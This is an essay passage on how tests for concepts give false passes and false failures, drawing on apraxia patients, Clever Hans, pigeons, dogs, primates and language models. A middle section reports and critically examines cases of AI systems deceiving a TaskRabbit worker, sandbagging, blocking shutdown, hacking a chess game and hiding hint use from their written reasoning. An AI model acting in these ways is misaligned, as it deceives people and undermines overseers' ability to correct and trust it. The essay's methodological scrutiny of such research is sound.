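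Owning the object helps less in Alzheimer's disease, which damages memory more widely. Chrysikou, Giovannetti and Libon (2015), in *The Advantage of Familiar Objects in Alzheimer's Dementia*, tested 11 patients with their own household objects and with laboratory copies. The patients gave more informative descriptions of how they would use their own objects, but the differences in naming them, recognising them as their own and demonstrating their use were not statistically significant.

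### Patients who know what a tool is for and cannot use it

Apraxia is a loss of skilled action that is not explained by paralysis, loss of feeling or trouble understanding language. It often follows a stroke on the left side of the brain. A patient asked to light a candle may light it correctly and then try to smoke it.

Such a mistake could mean that the patient no longer knows what a candle is. In 1989 and 1992, Cynthia Ochipa and colleagues attributed some patients' misuse of tools to lost knowledge of what the tools are for. If they are right, these patients have lost part of the concept as well as the skill, so they are not examples of people who have one without the other.

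The opposite pattern better fits a proposal Morlaas made in 1928, that people with apraxia can identify objects and remember what they were made for, but do not know how to use them for that purpose. Hodges, Spatt and Patterson (1999), in *What and How*, tested a patient of this kind. A disease called corticobasal degeneration had damaged the patient's parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain. The patient's knowledge of what objects were for was close to normal, but the patient used the same objects badly. Other researchers have described several more people who cannot use objects correctly despite knowing about them.

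Some patients know what a tool is for but not how to move it. In 2002, Laurel Buxbaum and Eleanor Saffran found that patients with apraxia could be bad at judging which tools people handle in similar ways, such as scissors and pliers, yet relatively good at judging which have similar functions, such as scissors and a knife. The patients did not have to make any gestures, so clumsiness cannot explain their errors. In 1991, Angela Sirigu's team had described a patient, FB, who could show how to handle objects whose function he did not recognise.

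Manipulation knowledge can be tested by asking which tools people handle alike, or by asking whether a pictured hand is in the right position for a tool. Researchers have used the two tests interchangeably, but *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying action tool knowledge tasks* (2025) cites patients who pass one and fail the other. A patient who fails at comparing tools may therefore know how to hold each of them.

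Clinicians often ask patients to mime using a tool, which makes apraxia look worse than it is. In the studies that Baumard and colleagues reviewed, people with damage to the left side of the brain averaged 66 per cent on miming, compared with 92 per cent for healthy people. When they held the real tool and had its usual object in front of them, the patients averaged 84 per cent and healthy people 97 per cent. Miming requires a patient to guess which action the examiner has in mind. *Pantomime of tool use* gives the example of someone who uses newspapers to light fires but is expected to mime reading one.

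Tests can also miss a loss of skill. *Ideational and conceptual apraxia by cerebral infarction in the left basal ganglia* (2026) describes a woman who had trouble with tools and with machines such as cash dispensers after two strokes, although she had no paralysis or language disorder. She scored normally on a standard apraxia test. The test used routine tasks, such as lighting a candle or putting a letter in an envelope, which she may have done out of habit.

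### Tools that nobody has seen before

Someone who uses a hammer correctly might be remembering how people use hammers or working it out from the hammer's shape and weight. Goldenberg and Hagmann (1998), in *Tool Use and Mechanical Problem-Solving in Apraxia*, separated the two by using tools that patients could not have seen before, so patients could not rely on remembering what the tools were for. From several of these tools, the patient had to choose the one whose end would engage with a cylinder in a socket and lift it out.

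Their 42 patients with damage to the left side of the brain scored 85 per cent on the novel tools, while healthy people scored 100. On familiar tools, the scores were 92 and 99 per cent. Both gaps are modest, and the healthy people scored at or near the maximum, so the averages cannot show which of the two abilities suffered more. The abilities tended to fail together, but some patients were impaired in only one.

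The nine people with semantic dementia in the 2000 study performed completely normally on this test, although they were markedly impaired with everyday objects. The patient with corticobasal degeneration knew what ordinary tools were for but did badly with novel ones. The dementia patients seem to have still understood how things hook, grip and lift but no longer known what particular things were, which is close to losing the concept "hammer" while keeping "thing that strikes hard".

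People with semantic dementia use this mechanical skill less than one might expect to work out what an unfamiliar-seeming hammer is for. Bozeat, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2002), in *When objects lose their meaning*, found that eight patients' relatively good mechanical skills did little to help them use real objects. Many everyday tools have shapes that allow several uses, and working out a possible use is easier than working out the usual one. An examiner who scores only the conventional use would mark a patient wrong for a sensible but unconventional one.

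### Stored movements or reasoning about materials

The oldest explanation of apraxia is that brain damage destroys stored memories of skilled movements or blocks access to them. Hugo Liepmann held a version of this view in the early twentieth century, and Buxbaum's laboratory has defended a modern version, in which areas on the left side of the brain store memories of familiar actions with objects. The psychologist François Osiurak argues that tool use depends instead on technical reasoning, the ability to work out what one material can do to another.

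Technical reasoning uses general principles, such as that cutting needs a dense material against one that gives way, rather than a stored description of a hammer or a knife. The relevant properties are relative. Pencil lead, for example, crumbles against paper but not against leather. The person works out the mechanical action first, and the hand movements follow from it. Didier Le Gall, one of Osiurak's collaborators, observed patients who kept trying to drive a screw with a screwdriver after its blade had been removed. They appeared to know the movement but not what the blade did.

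Osiurak, Jarry and colleagues (2009), in *Unusual use of objects after unilateral brain damage*, tested 20 people with strokes on the left side of the brain, 11 with strokes on the right, and 41 healthy people. Each person used ten familiar tools on their usual objects, then attempted 24 unusual tasks, each of them twice. Some tasks required the working end of a tool, such as driving a screw with a knife blade, and others required the handle, such as pounding in a nail with a screwdriver handle. The rest were impossible, such as sawing wood with a spoon, and the right answer was to point to a card marked "NO".

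Stored movements should help little with the unusual tasks, because nobody has practised them. So if familiar tool use relied on stored movements, patients could fail at one kind of task and succeed at the other. But the patients with left-sided damage who had difficulty with familiar tools all had difficulty with the unusual tasks too, and scores on the two were strongly correlated. Neither correlated significantly with scores on tests of what tools are for.

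This is good evidence that common and uncommon uses of tools share something. It is weaker evidence that conceptual knowledge plays no part, since 20 patients are too few to rule out a moderate correlation and the study used a strict threshold for significance. The severity of patients' language problems also correlated with both kinds of tool use, so part of the link may reflect how much of the brain the stroke had damaged. The results also did not fully match the theory, which predicts that some patients will choose the right action but carry it out with the wrong part of the tool. No patient made disproportionately many such errors, perhaps because healthy people made them too.

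The semantic dementia findings pose a more serious problem for Osiurak, because those patients reason normally about novel tools and still misuse familiar ones. He answers that the examiner usually hands them a tool by itself. To demonstrate a hammer with no nail in sight, a patient must remember that hammers go with nails, which takes semantic knowledge. Once the nail is there, reasoning should be enough. But in the second study by Bozeat and colleagues, having the usual object present helped only patients with moderate losses, and the researchers inferred that some of the concept has to remain for the extra information to help. If reasoning were enough, the severely impaired patients should have benefited as well.

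The way patients pick up tools is also evidence for stored knowledge. Sunderland, Wilkins and Dineen (2011), in *Tool use and action planning in apraxia*, presented tools upside down, so that people had to turn their hand over before grasping them. Patients with apraxia often failed to turn their hand for the tools but had little difficulty doing so for abstract objects. A general failure to reason about shape should have affected both. The result makes more sense if people use stored knowledge of how to hold a familiar tool and these patients have trouble retrieving it.

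Osiurak, Federico and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the physical world to our ends*, looked for technical reasoning in healthy brains. They scanned 34 people choosing tools to move a cube trapped in a glass box, and 35 others solving puzzles about pouring water, abstract patterns and the endings of cartoon stories. A small region of the left parietal lobe called area PF was active when a task required physical understanding, whether or not it involved a tool, but not when people worked on the abstract patterns. This supports the claim that the brain handles physical problems in a distinctive way. It does not establish how people use a hammer, because none of the tasks involved using a familiar tool and a scan cannot show that the activity was necessary for success.

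Seifert, Gulde and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of left ventro-dorsal stream stimulation on novel tool use*, came closer to testing whether particular brain areas are necessary for using a novel tool. They used magnetic pulses to disturb one of two areas on the left side of the brain in 37 healthy people who were about to choose a novel tool and lift a cylinder with it. One was the front part of the supramarginal gyrus, the fold of the parietal lobe that contains area PF. The pulses made some movements slower or less direct, but people succeeded as often as they did with sham pulses. The researchers suggest that the participants compensated. They may have, and three brief pulses are much milder than a stroke, but the experiment does not directly support the view that either area is necessary for solving the problem.

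People may use tools by combining stored knowledge with reasoning. Georg Goldenberg, who devised the novel-tools test with Hagmann, thinks that people need stored manipulation knowledge only for expert uses, such as sculpting with a hammer or playing the violin. *Limb apraxia and active inference in the visuomotor pathways* (2026) proposes a model in which stored knowledge supplies expectations about an action and reasoning fits them to the tool in hand. Either account would explain why patients can have trouble using a familiar tool after losing either the concept of it or their mechanical understanding. The evidence fits a combination of stored knowledge and reasoning better than it fits the claim that reasoning alone is enough.

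### Inferring separate capacities from opposite failures

When one patient does well on task A and badly on task B, task B may just be harder. A second patient who does well on B and badly on A makes that explanation much less likely. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and usually infer that each task requires something the other does not.

In 1999, Hodges, Spatt and Patterson studied two patients with semantic dementia and one with corticobasal degeneration. The two with semantic dementia did badly when tested on what objects are for, but easily solved the novel-tools test. The patient with corticobasal degeneration showed the reverse pattern. So knowing what a tool is for and working out how an unfamiliar one could work must draw on at least partly different capacities.

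There is good evidence that people can know what a tool is for and be unable to use it. The evidence that people can use a tool without knowing what it is for is weaker, because all three patients had trouble with familiar tools and their successes involved a patient's own possessions, hobbies, or objects whose shape reveals their use. Even in these cases, the concept may be damaged rather than gone, and what remains could help someone use a tin opener even if it is too weak for them to pass a picture-matching test.

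The samples are also small. Three patients can show that a combination of strengths and weaknesses is possible, but not how common it is, and researchers are more likely to write up a striking case than an ordinary one. *Relationship between Object-Related Gestures and the Fractionated Object Knowledge System* (Bartolo, Daumüller and colleagues, 2007) reports a double dissociation between solving mechanical problems and using several familiar objects together, which seems to contradict Osiurak's account. But a patient who fails with novel tools and manages familiar ones may have a mild reasoning problem that shows up only in the harder task. A patient with the opposite pattern may have lost a part of technical reasoning that the novel-tools test does not measure.

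Nearly all these patients also learned to use their tools while they still had the concepts. Someone with semantic dementia who opens a tin may be using a skill she could not have learned without once knowing what a tin opener was. Her case shows at most that the skill can outlast the concept. The novel tools avoid part of this problem, because patients had no earlier knowledge of them. But the patients still had decades of experience with other tools, and many of the concepts that go with it.

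## Passing a test without the concept, and failing it with the concept

Any test of a concept can produce a false pass, where the subject succeeds without the concept, or a false failure, where the subject has the concept but fails anyway. For example, a patient who uses a tin opener correctly may have lost the concept of one, and a patient who fails a picture-matching test may still have part of it. For more than a century, people who study animals have worried mostly about false passes, largely because of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from his questioners.

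### The horse that answered questions

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten was showing visitors in Berlin that his horse, Hans, could answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans appeared to add, read, count objects and know the calendar. A commission of 13 experts found no trickery, according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*. Von Osten himself believed in Hans's abilities, and thought the horse's hearing was so acute that it could pick up questions he asked silently.

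Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1907), compared the horse's answers when the questioner knew the answer with those when nobody present did. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right in 98 per cent of 42 trials if the questioner knew the number, and in 8 per cent of 49 trials if not. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right, compared with 29 out of 31 when the men knew the sum.

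Hans was therefore getting the answers from people, and Pfungst used blinders to find out how. With large blinders on, Hans was right 89 per cent of the time when he could see the questioner, but only twice in 35 trials when he certainly could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort cannot explain the failures. An earlier set of blinders had been too small, and in about a third of those trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. He got 72 per cent of these doubtful trials right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse saw nothing, which made it look as though Hans didn't need to see anyone.

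The cue was a small movement of the head. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 and stayed bent over until the horse had tapped 14 times. Hans would also start tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note.

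The same cue explained the horse's mistakes. Hans was often wrong by one, which looked like a counting slip, but Pfungst could produce these errors by moving his head slightly too early or too late. If he moved while the hoof was on its way down, Hans sometimes pulled it back just before it touched the ground, as if he had caught his own mistake. Because the wrong answers followed the timing of the head movement, they were strong evidence that Hans was watching heads. A test that looks for the errors a particular mechanism would produce, as well as for successes, is called a signature test.

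Later writers often get the cue wrong. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of machine learning, attributes it to facial expressions, and *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the trainer's breathing. Pfungst tested breathing and found that it made no difference. He also reports that the questioner could even turn his back to the horse.

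Hans's skill was reacting, in about a third of a second, to movements so small that people who didn't know about them never noticed them, even when they watched closely. He knew how to tap until a head moved, and his audience described this as knowing arithmetic.

Pfungst concluded that Hans could not read, count or calculate. His experiments show that Hans was not doing any of these things when he answered, which is a slightly weaker claim. Hans never seemed to look at the objects he was supposed to count. A horse that can get every answer by watching a person's head has no reason to look at anything else, so Hans's failures without the cue are weak evidence of what he could have learned from different training.

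### Pigeons, photographs and tags

Hans got the right answers without the concept by following a surface rule, one based on how things look or where they are. Some animals that solve the trap tube, a puzzle in which food can fall into a hole, may do the same. The rule is harder to find when a test has no single obvious cue. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to sort photographs by whether there were people in them. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* reports that a pigeon earned a reward for pecking at a picture with a person in it, and nothing for pecking at one without. People in photographs vary a good deal, so a pigeon that sorts the pictures well might seem to have the concept "person".

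But pigeons have since learned to tell cubist from impressionist paintings and, in images of breast tissue, malignant samples from benign ones. Few people would say that a pigeon that can identify malignant tissue has the concept of cancer. If sorting pictures is not enough to show that a pigeon has that concept, it is not enough to show that it has the concept of a person either. Pigeons live among people and may well have some concept of them, but the evidence would have to come from something other than sorting pictures.

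Later research on pigeons' vision suggests how the birds could sort the photographs without the concept. When pigeons have to tell images apart, they attend more to local details than to the overall arrangement, according to *Searching for Face-Category Representation in the Avian Visual Forebrain*. A pigeon that relied entirely on details, such as a hand or a patch of skin, should keep pecking at a photograph of a person even after someone cuts it up and shuffles the pieces.

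Pigeons also use broader cues. *Mechanisms of object recognition* describes an experiment in which pigeons and people learned to distinguish four simple objects. Both relied more on features that stay much the same from different angles, such as the way edges meet, than on features that change, such as shading. Pigeons are still sensitive to changes in an object's size, position, shading and angle. These findings come from other pictures, so they do not establish which cues Herrnstein and Loveland's birds used.

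Someone who has a concept may also rely on a detail. A man may pick out a friend in a crowd by her red coat. If the woman in the coat turns out to be a stranger, he realises his mistake, because he was using the coat only as a clue to find his friend. By Colin Allen's standard, a pigeon would similarly need to show that it can detect when it has pecked at the wrong picture and learn to do better.

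Machine-learning researchers use the term "Clever Hans predictors", after the horse, for programs that get the right answer from an irrelevant cue, also called a shortcut. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) is best known for its example of an image classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's tag on the pictures. Testing the classifier on new photographs would not expose the shortcut if they came from the same photographer. The tester would need pictures of horses without the tag, or tagged pictures of something else.

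Language models can use a similar cue. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, sometimes hidden in data attached to the question. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but they mentioned the hint in their written reasoning only 20 to 30 per cent of the time. Someone reading that reasoning would usually have missed the cue, as von Osten's visitors did.

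A model may also have seen the questions before. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) cite evidence that GPT-4 had trained on solutions to problems from a programming contest. It did much worse on problems from the same contest that were not in its training data. New questions can avoid this problem, but Millière and Buckner also worry about giving models tests designed for people.

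One such test checks whether a child understands that someone can have a false belief, for example about where a toy is after somebody has moved it. A child's correct answer is good evidence of this understanding because psychologists know a lot about how children think and develop. A model might give the same answer by using patterns in the many descriptions of this test in its training data. The same score would then support different conclusions about the child and the model.

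### Observers who supply the concept

Von Osten's visitors already had the concept of addition, and they used it to describe what the horse did. Researchers who tried to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s made a similar mistake, according to Summerfield and colleagues. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe who learned 132 signs from American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird", and people thought she had combined the words to make a new name.

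This is one reading of the two signs. But there was water in front of Washoe, and a bird, so she may have named one and then the other. To decide between these readings, a researcher would need to know how often she paired signs that made no sense together. If she did so often, an occasional apt pair would be unsurprising. The observers wrote down the impressive combinations and had no estimate of how many to expect by chance.

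The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees in Africa. But when he analyzed recordings of Nim's exchanges with his teachers, he found that the teachers were unwittingly prompting Nim to make the signs they expected. Nim's longest "sentences" also had little structure. One was 16 signs long but used only five different signs, "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you", repeated in a jumble. Terrace proposed that the apes had learned that signing a lot about a treat made it arrive sooner.

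Terrace's explanation fits Nim well but Sarah less well. Sarah, a chimpanzee who communicated with tokens, could recognise some differences in meaning that depended on word order. An animal that produces many signs until a reward comes does not need to notice their order. However, recognising a few such differences is much less than having a language.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see the same habits in research on whether AI systems "scheme", that is, covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers do not want. In a much-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out machines. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. The researcher's prompts are not public, so outsiders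 cannot check whether they encouraged the lie, as Nim's teachers encouraged his signs.

Other experiments lack a comparison that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. In one, researchers told a model to answer questions wrongly when the right answers might reveal dangerous information. The model did so, and the researchers took this as a warning that models can hide their abilities from evaluators. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the result might show only that models follow instructions.

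Summerfield and colleagues make a similar point about models that were told both to keep solving problems and to shut down, and that sometimes blocked the shutdown, which may look like a wish to survive. They suggest a comparison in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and also told that another dessert is better. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, the conflict between instructions could explain the blocked shutdowns without any concern for survival.

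The dessert case is a good transfer test because it keeps the conflict but removes the sinister story. It would do less to explain away other results. For example, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74 per cent of one set of chess games against a powerful program, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 often hacked the game. Their criticism covers experiments published by 2025, and they do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in later models. For some purposes, the behaviour also matters more than the concept, since a model that lies without understanding what a lie is can still mislead someone.

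### Dogs that lost track of the food

A false failure often comes from an auxiliary demand, something a test requires besides the capacity it is meant to measure. An ape that will not touch a strange tool fails a test of tool use regardless of what it understands. Such demands can be hard to find, as shown by research on whether dogs have object permanence, the knowledge that an object still exists when it is out of sight.

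In the usual test, an experimenter puts a toy or treat in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, and leaves the object there. The experimenter then shows the dog that the container is empty. The dog did not see the transfer, but it can work out that the object is behind the screen. Psychologists call this an invisible displacement, and children can generally solve it by about age two.

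Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, treat the dogs' poor results on this test as a false failure, because the dogs paid attention to the container and followed it instead of the object. In support, Müller, Riemer and colleagues (2014), in *The use of a displacement device negatively affects the performance of dogs*, found that such a container lowers dogs' scores even on visible displacements, where they do not have to infer a hidden transfer.

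In 1993 Sylvain Gagnon and François Doré reported that dogs could solve invisible displacements. Later experiments suggested that dogs might have been guided by the position of the container or the experimenter, so some of the early successes may have been false passes, like Hans's.

Other experimenters used no container. They put food in one of two boxes at the ends of a beam and turned the beam through half a circle while the dog watched. The dogs failed to find the food. After a half-turn the scene looks the same as before, but an empty box is now where the full one was. The dogs succeeded when the beam turned only a quarter of a circle, which avoided this confusion, and when it stayed still and their owners led them halfway round it. They failed again if a screen hid the turning beam, so they were not simply smelling the food.

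A dog might pass even the quarter-turn test without the concept, just by keeping its eyes on the right box as it moved. To check this, experimenters made dogs wait before searching, with a barrier in the way or the lights off. Some dogs then became much less accurate, but others did about as well as before, which suggests they remembered where the food was.

In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Thomas Zentall and Kristina Pattison conclude that dogs can understand invisible displacements. They also report evidence from a method in which researchers show an animal an outcome that should surprise it and look for signs of surprise. The dog does not have to search in this test, so trouble with searching cannot hide what it knows. Each result alone has another explanation, but the case for dogs is persuasive because methods with different weaknesses lead to the same conclusion.

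### Models that stumbled over the question

Before a language model receives text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or groups of digits. Voudouris and colleagues argue that this has made models look worse at arithmetic than they are. They cite work by Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse in which models did much better on sums when the researchers reduced the problems this splitting caused.

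The way software splits numbers into tokens could make addition harder. Suppose it groups digits in threes from the left. In the sum 1234 + 567, the first number becomes "123" and "4", while the second stays whole as "567". The model has to add the 4 to the 7, but the 4 is alone in one token and the 7 is at the end of another. Grouping from the right gives "1" and "234", and 234 lines up with 567. A person who can add but gets muddled when the columns are out of line has a problem with layout. If the model improves after regrouping, that suggests its problem is also partly one of layout, though it doesn't show that the model has the concept of addition.

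Asking for a judgement can also be an auxiliary demand. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses an experiment on grammar by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank. One way to test a model is to show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which sentence is better. Another is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Models often did better on the second test. The first also requires the ability to make explicit judgements about grammar, which young children develop long after they begin to speak grammatically.

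A model sometimes fails because it has too few processing steps to work on the problem. Jonas Geiping's team built an experimental model that can repeat an internal processing step before it answers. In one test sentence, someone makes small lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few steps, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big. After more steps, it favoured "glow sticks", the right answer, so the first answer alone would have been a poor guide to its ability.

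Chaz Firestone's case for fair comparison builds on the distinction between competence and performance, and it applies directly to these examples. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises his argument that people and machines may perform differently because researchers give them the task in different ways, so a gap in performance need not reflect a gap in competence. Even an identical test can be unfair if one side needs instructions that the other doesn't.

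Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a study by Yair Lakretz's team, which found that people beat language models on sentences with several nested clauses, where the verb has to agree with a distant subject. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got no help, not even an example. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than the people had faced. The examples may have taught the models something new, but the training may have done the same for the people, so the original comparison cannot support a claim that only people have the capacity.

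Someone who thinks an animal or machine has a concept can always blame its failure on some auxiliary demand. Millière and Buckner warn that such explanations need independent evidence, which researchers rarely supply even for people. A good explanation should let us predict what happens without the demand. If tokenization causes errors in arithmetic, models should make fewer errors when the digits line up, and Singh and Strouse found that they did.

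In other cases the explanation is still disputed. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person at letter puzzles, such as working out how ABC became ABE and changing MNO in the same way. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then scrambled the order of the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the scrambled version requires counting along the new alphabet, which models of the time did badly without a tool such as a programming language. People also have to keep track of the letters, but they can look back at the alphabet in front of them.

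Webb's reply makes the testable prediction that help with counting will restore the models' scores. If it does, the failure on scrambled alphabets is weak evidence against analogical reasoning. But if a model could reason only about alphabets it had seen thousands of times, it would have very little of the general ability that Webb's team wants to credit it with, even if all its other failures were attributed to auxiliary demands.

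### Success by another route

Someone may also refuse to credit a machine that passes every test, because it works differently from a person. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism. They imagine a model that has learned a general method of addition unlike the human one. If the method works for new numbers as well as familiar ones, they argue, the model is competent at addition. A model that only looked up memorised sums would not be.

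On this view, relying on a photographer's tag is a problem because the tag doesn't help with other people's photographs, and calling it the classifier's own way of recognising horses would be no defence. The view is harder to apply to a classifier that relies on texture. Voudouris and colleagues count dependence on textures as a false pass, because image classifiers can fail after changes too small for people to see. Yet the texture of a horse's coat, unlike the tag, is a feature of the horse. It is therefore better to ask how far the method generalises than whether a person would use it.

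People are still the only clear example we have of thinking with language, and models learn from what people write, so human thought may seem a reasonable standard. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to begin there, but they object to making the human mechanism part of the definition of a capacity. If only a brain can count as adding, no experiment could show that a computer adds.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, go further and question whether researchers should test language models on benchmarks made for people. For many purposes they don't need to, but it is hard to avoid a human reference point when testing whether a machine has a concept like "hammer", because that concept is a human one.

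Millière and Rathkopf's argument also shows more about competence than about concepts. A pocket calculator has a general method for adding and can add numbers nobody has entered before. It cannot use the idea of a sum for anything else, such as noticing that a bill is too high. Evans and Camp expect a thinker to combine a concept freely with others, so by their standards being able to add is not enough for having the concept of a sum. We can therefore accept that a machine can add in its own way and still ask what else it can do with what it knows.

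### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule for interpreting animal behavior. If a lower psychological capacity can explain what an animal did, we should not explain it by a higher one. Under this rule, now called Morgan's canon, we should explain Hans's answers by his ability to notice movement, not by an ability to do arithmetic. Summerfield and colleagues recommend a similar principle for AI. For example, they think it is premature to say that a model "knows that it is being evaluated" just because it can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations.

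Morgan's canon is a useful corrective for people who tend to see minds like their own everywhere, and it prompts researchers to look for a simpler explanation that they can test. But an explanation can be simple in one way and complicated in another. A pigeon with the concept "person" would need one rule for all the photographs, whereas a pigeon without it might need a long list of details. The canon favours the long list because recognising details is a lower capacity than having a concept.

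A more serious objection is that the canon reduces false passes but increases false failures. Researchers who always choose the lower capacity when the evidence is unclear will sometimes deny an animal a concept it has. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, who coined the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other creatures by an inflated picture of human thought, warns against fighting one bias by entrenching another. People often act from habit and follow surface rules too, so a standard that excludes every habit and shortcut would exclude much of what people do.

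Elliott Sober's alternative, which Millière and Rathkopf quote, is that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". Pfungst's work supports him. Someone applying the canon would have doubted from the start that the horse could do arithmetic, but could not have learned about the head movements that way. Pfungst's tests showed that Hans needed to see the questioner, and Pfungst discovered the movements by watching von Osten closely. A horse that could add would have passed the tests in which nobody else knew the answer.

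Sober's advice is harder to follow when the evidence has run out and someone has to make a decision. The sensible default then depends on which mistake would do more harm. A false pass is the worse mistake for someone deciding whether to announce that a horse can do arithmetic. But a rule that favours the humbler explanation is a poor guide for someone checking whether an AI system could carry out a cyberattack, because a false failure would do more harm there.

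Little depends on what Padana knew, so we don't need to guess. Under Morgan's canon, we should prefer the account that credits her with less knowledge, but we would learn more by offering her the hollow log and the heavy stone. Daniel Povinelli, however, doubts that behaviour alone could ever settle such a question.

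## What apes, monkeys and crows know about their tools

Povinelli reached that view after years of giving tools to chimpanzees. Much of the argument over his results concerns a plastic tube with a hole in it, which other researchers had first used with capuchin monkeys.

Visalberghi and Trinca (1989), in *Tool Use in Capuchin Monkeys*, put food in a tube that had no hole and gave sticks to four capuchins that had never seen the puzzle. Three of them began pushing the food out without training. The experimenters then supplied sticks that worked only if the monkeys combined or altered them. The monkeys always got the food in the end, but they made many errors and never stopped making them. They could have succeeded by poking things into the tube until something worked.

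### A tube with a trap in it

Persistence is no longer enough if the tube has a hole in the middle with a small trap beneath it. The food lies to one side of the hole, and the animal has to choose which end to put the stick into. Pushing from one end moves the food out of the tube, while pushing from the other moves it into the trap.

In 1994 Visalberghi and Limongelli reported in *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* that three of four capuchins did no better than chance over 140 trials each, although all four could push food out of a plain tube. The fourth, Rb, improved and got 95 per cent right over the last 60 trials.

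Rb might have understood that food falls into holes, but it could also have been following the rule "put the stick in the end farther from the food". Because the hole was in the middle, this rule always worked. When the experimenters moved the hole off-centre and placed the food so that the rule would fail, Rb succeeded on only 20 per cent of trials. Guessing would have succeeded on about half. Rb did worse because it kept using the far end, which is clearer evidence that it was following the rule than a chance score would have been.

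The experimenters also turned the tube over, so that the trap was above the food and could not catch anything. Rb kept avoiding it. The far-end rule predicts this too, since the rule does not involve the trap.

Chimpanzees did somewhat better. Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995), in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, found that two learned to avoid the trap, while the others stayed near chance. When the hole was off-centre, one of the two made a mistake only on its first attempt, and the other made three mistakes in 30 trials. They concluded that these two chimpanzees were not relying on distance and probably understood how their action caused the outcome.

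But the chimpanzees may have followed the far-end rule while the hole was in the middle, then learned a new one after a mistake or two, such as "push the food away from the hole". This rule works wherever the hole is. It is better than Rb's because it is based on the position of the hole, but an animal could follow it without knowing that things fall.

One of the chimpanzees Povinelli's team tested, Megan, also solved the tube. When they turned it over, she put the stick in the far end on 39 of 40 trials, although either end would have worked. Povinelli concluded that she did not understand how the trap worked. In *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000), he concluded more broadly that chimpanzees know little or nothing about things that cannot be observed, such as force and gravity.

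He also gave six chimpanzees a table with two rakes, each with food in front of it. One rake would drag its food into a hole, and the other would drag its food over a painted patch of the same size. Only one chimpanzee chose correctly more often than chance across all the test trials, but three of the six did so over the last ten trials. Some of them had apparently learned by trial and error, and they may have learned only to pull the rake with no hole in front of it.

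### People avoid the harmless trap too

In 2005, psychologists gave adult humans similar puzzles. Students used a stick to push sweets out of tubes, some with working traps and others with harmless ones. They tended to put the stick in the far end even when the choice of end made no difference. Another 19 people looked at drawings of Povinelli's table with a hole where it could not catch the food. When the hole was beyond the food, 15 people chose the rake on the side without the hole and two chose the other. When the hole was beside the food's path, 16 chose the side without the hole and one chose the other.

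Nobody would conclude from this that the students didn't understand falling. They may have preferred the far end because it meant pushing the sweet a shorter distance, and someone who knows that things fall into holes has a good reason to avoid one. Avoiding a harmless trap takes no extra effort, so there is no reason to stop. Megan's 39 trials are therefore poor evidence that she didn't understand traps, though they are no evidence that she did.

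Povinelli's chimpanzees, unlike the people, had no significant preference when the hole in the table was harmless. But most of them had also done no better than chance overall when the hole mattered, so it would be odd to credit them with knowing the difference, even though Povinelli's reasoning about Megan would count their indifference in their favour. An animal that ignores an upside-down trap may not recognise it as the thing it learned to avoid.

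### Taking away the tool

An ape pushing food through a tube has to manage a stick while thinking about the trap. Seed, Hanus and Call review experiments that reduced this demand in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (2011). Mulcahy and Call, in *How great apes perform on a modified trap-tube task*, used a wider tube so apes could pull the food towards them as well as push it away. Nine of the ten apes preferred to pull. Two orangutans and a chimpanzee solved the puzzle, in an average of 44 trials, and all three stopped avoiding the trap when it was upside down. They may have understood the trap, or they may have learned to avoid something that looked exactly like it.

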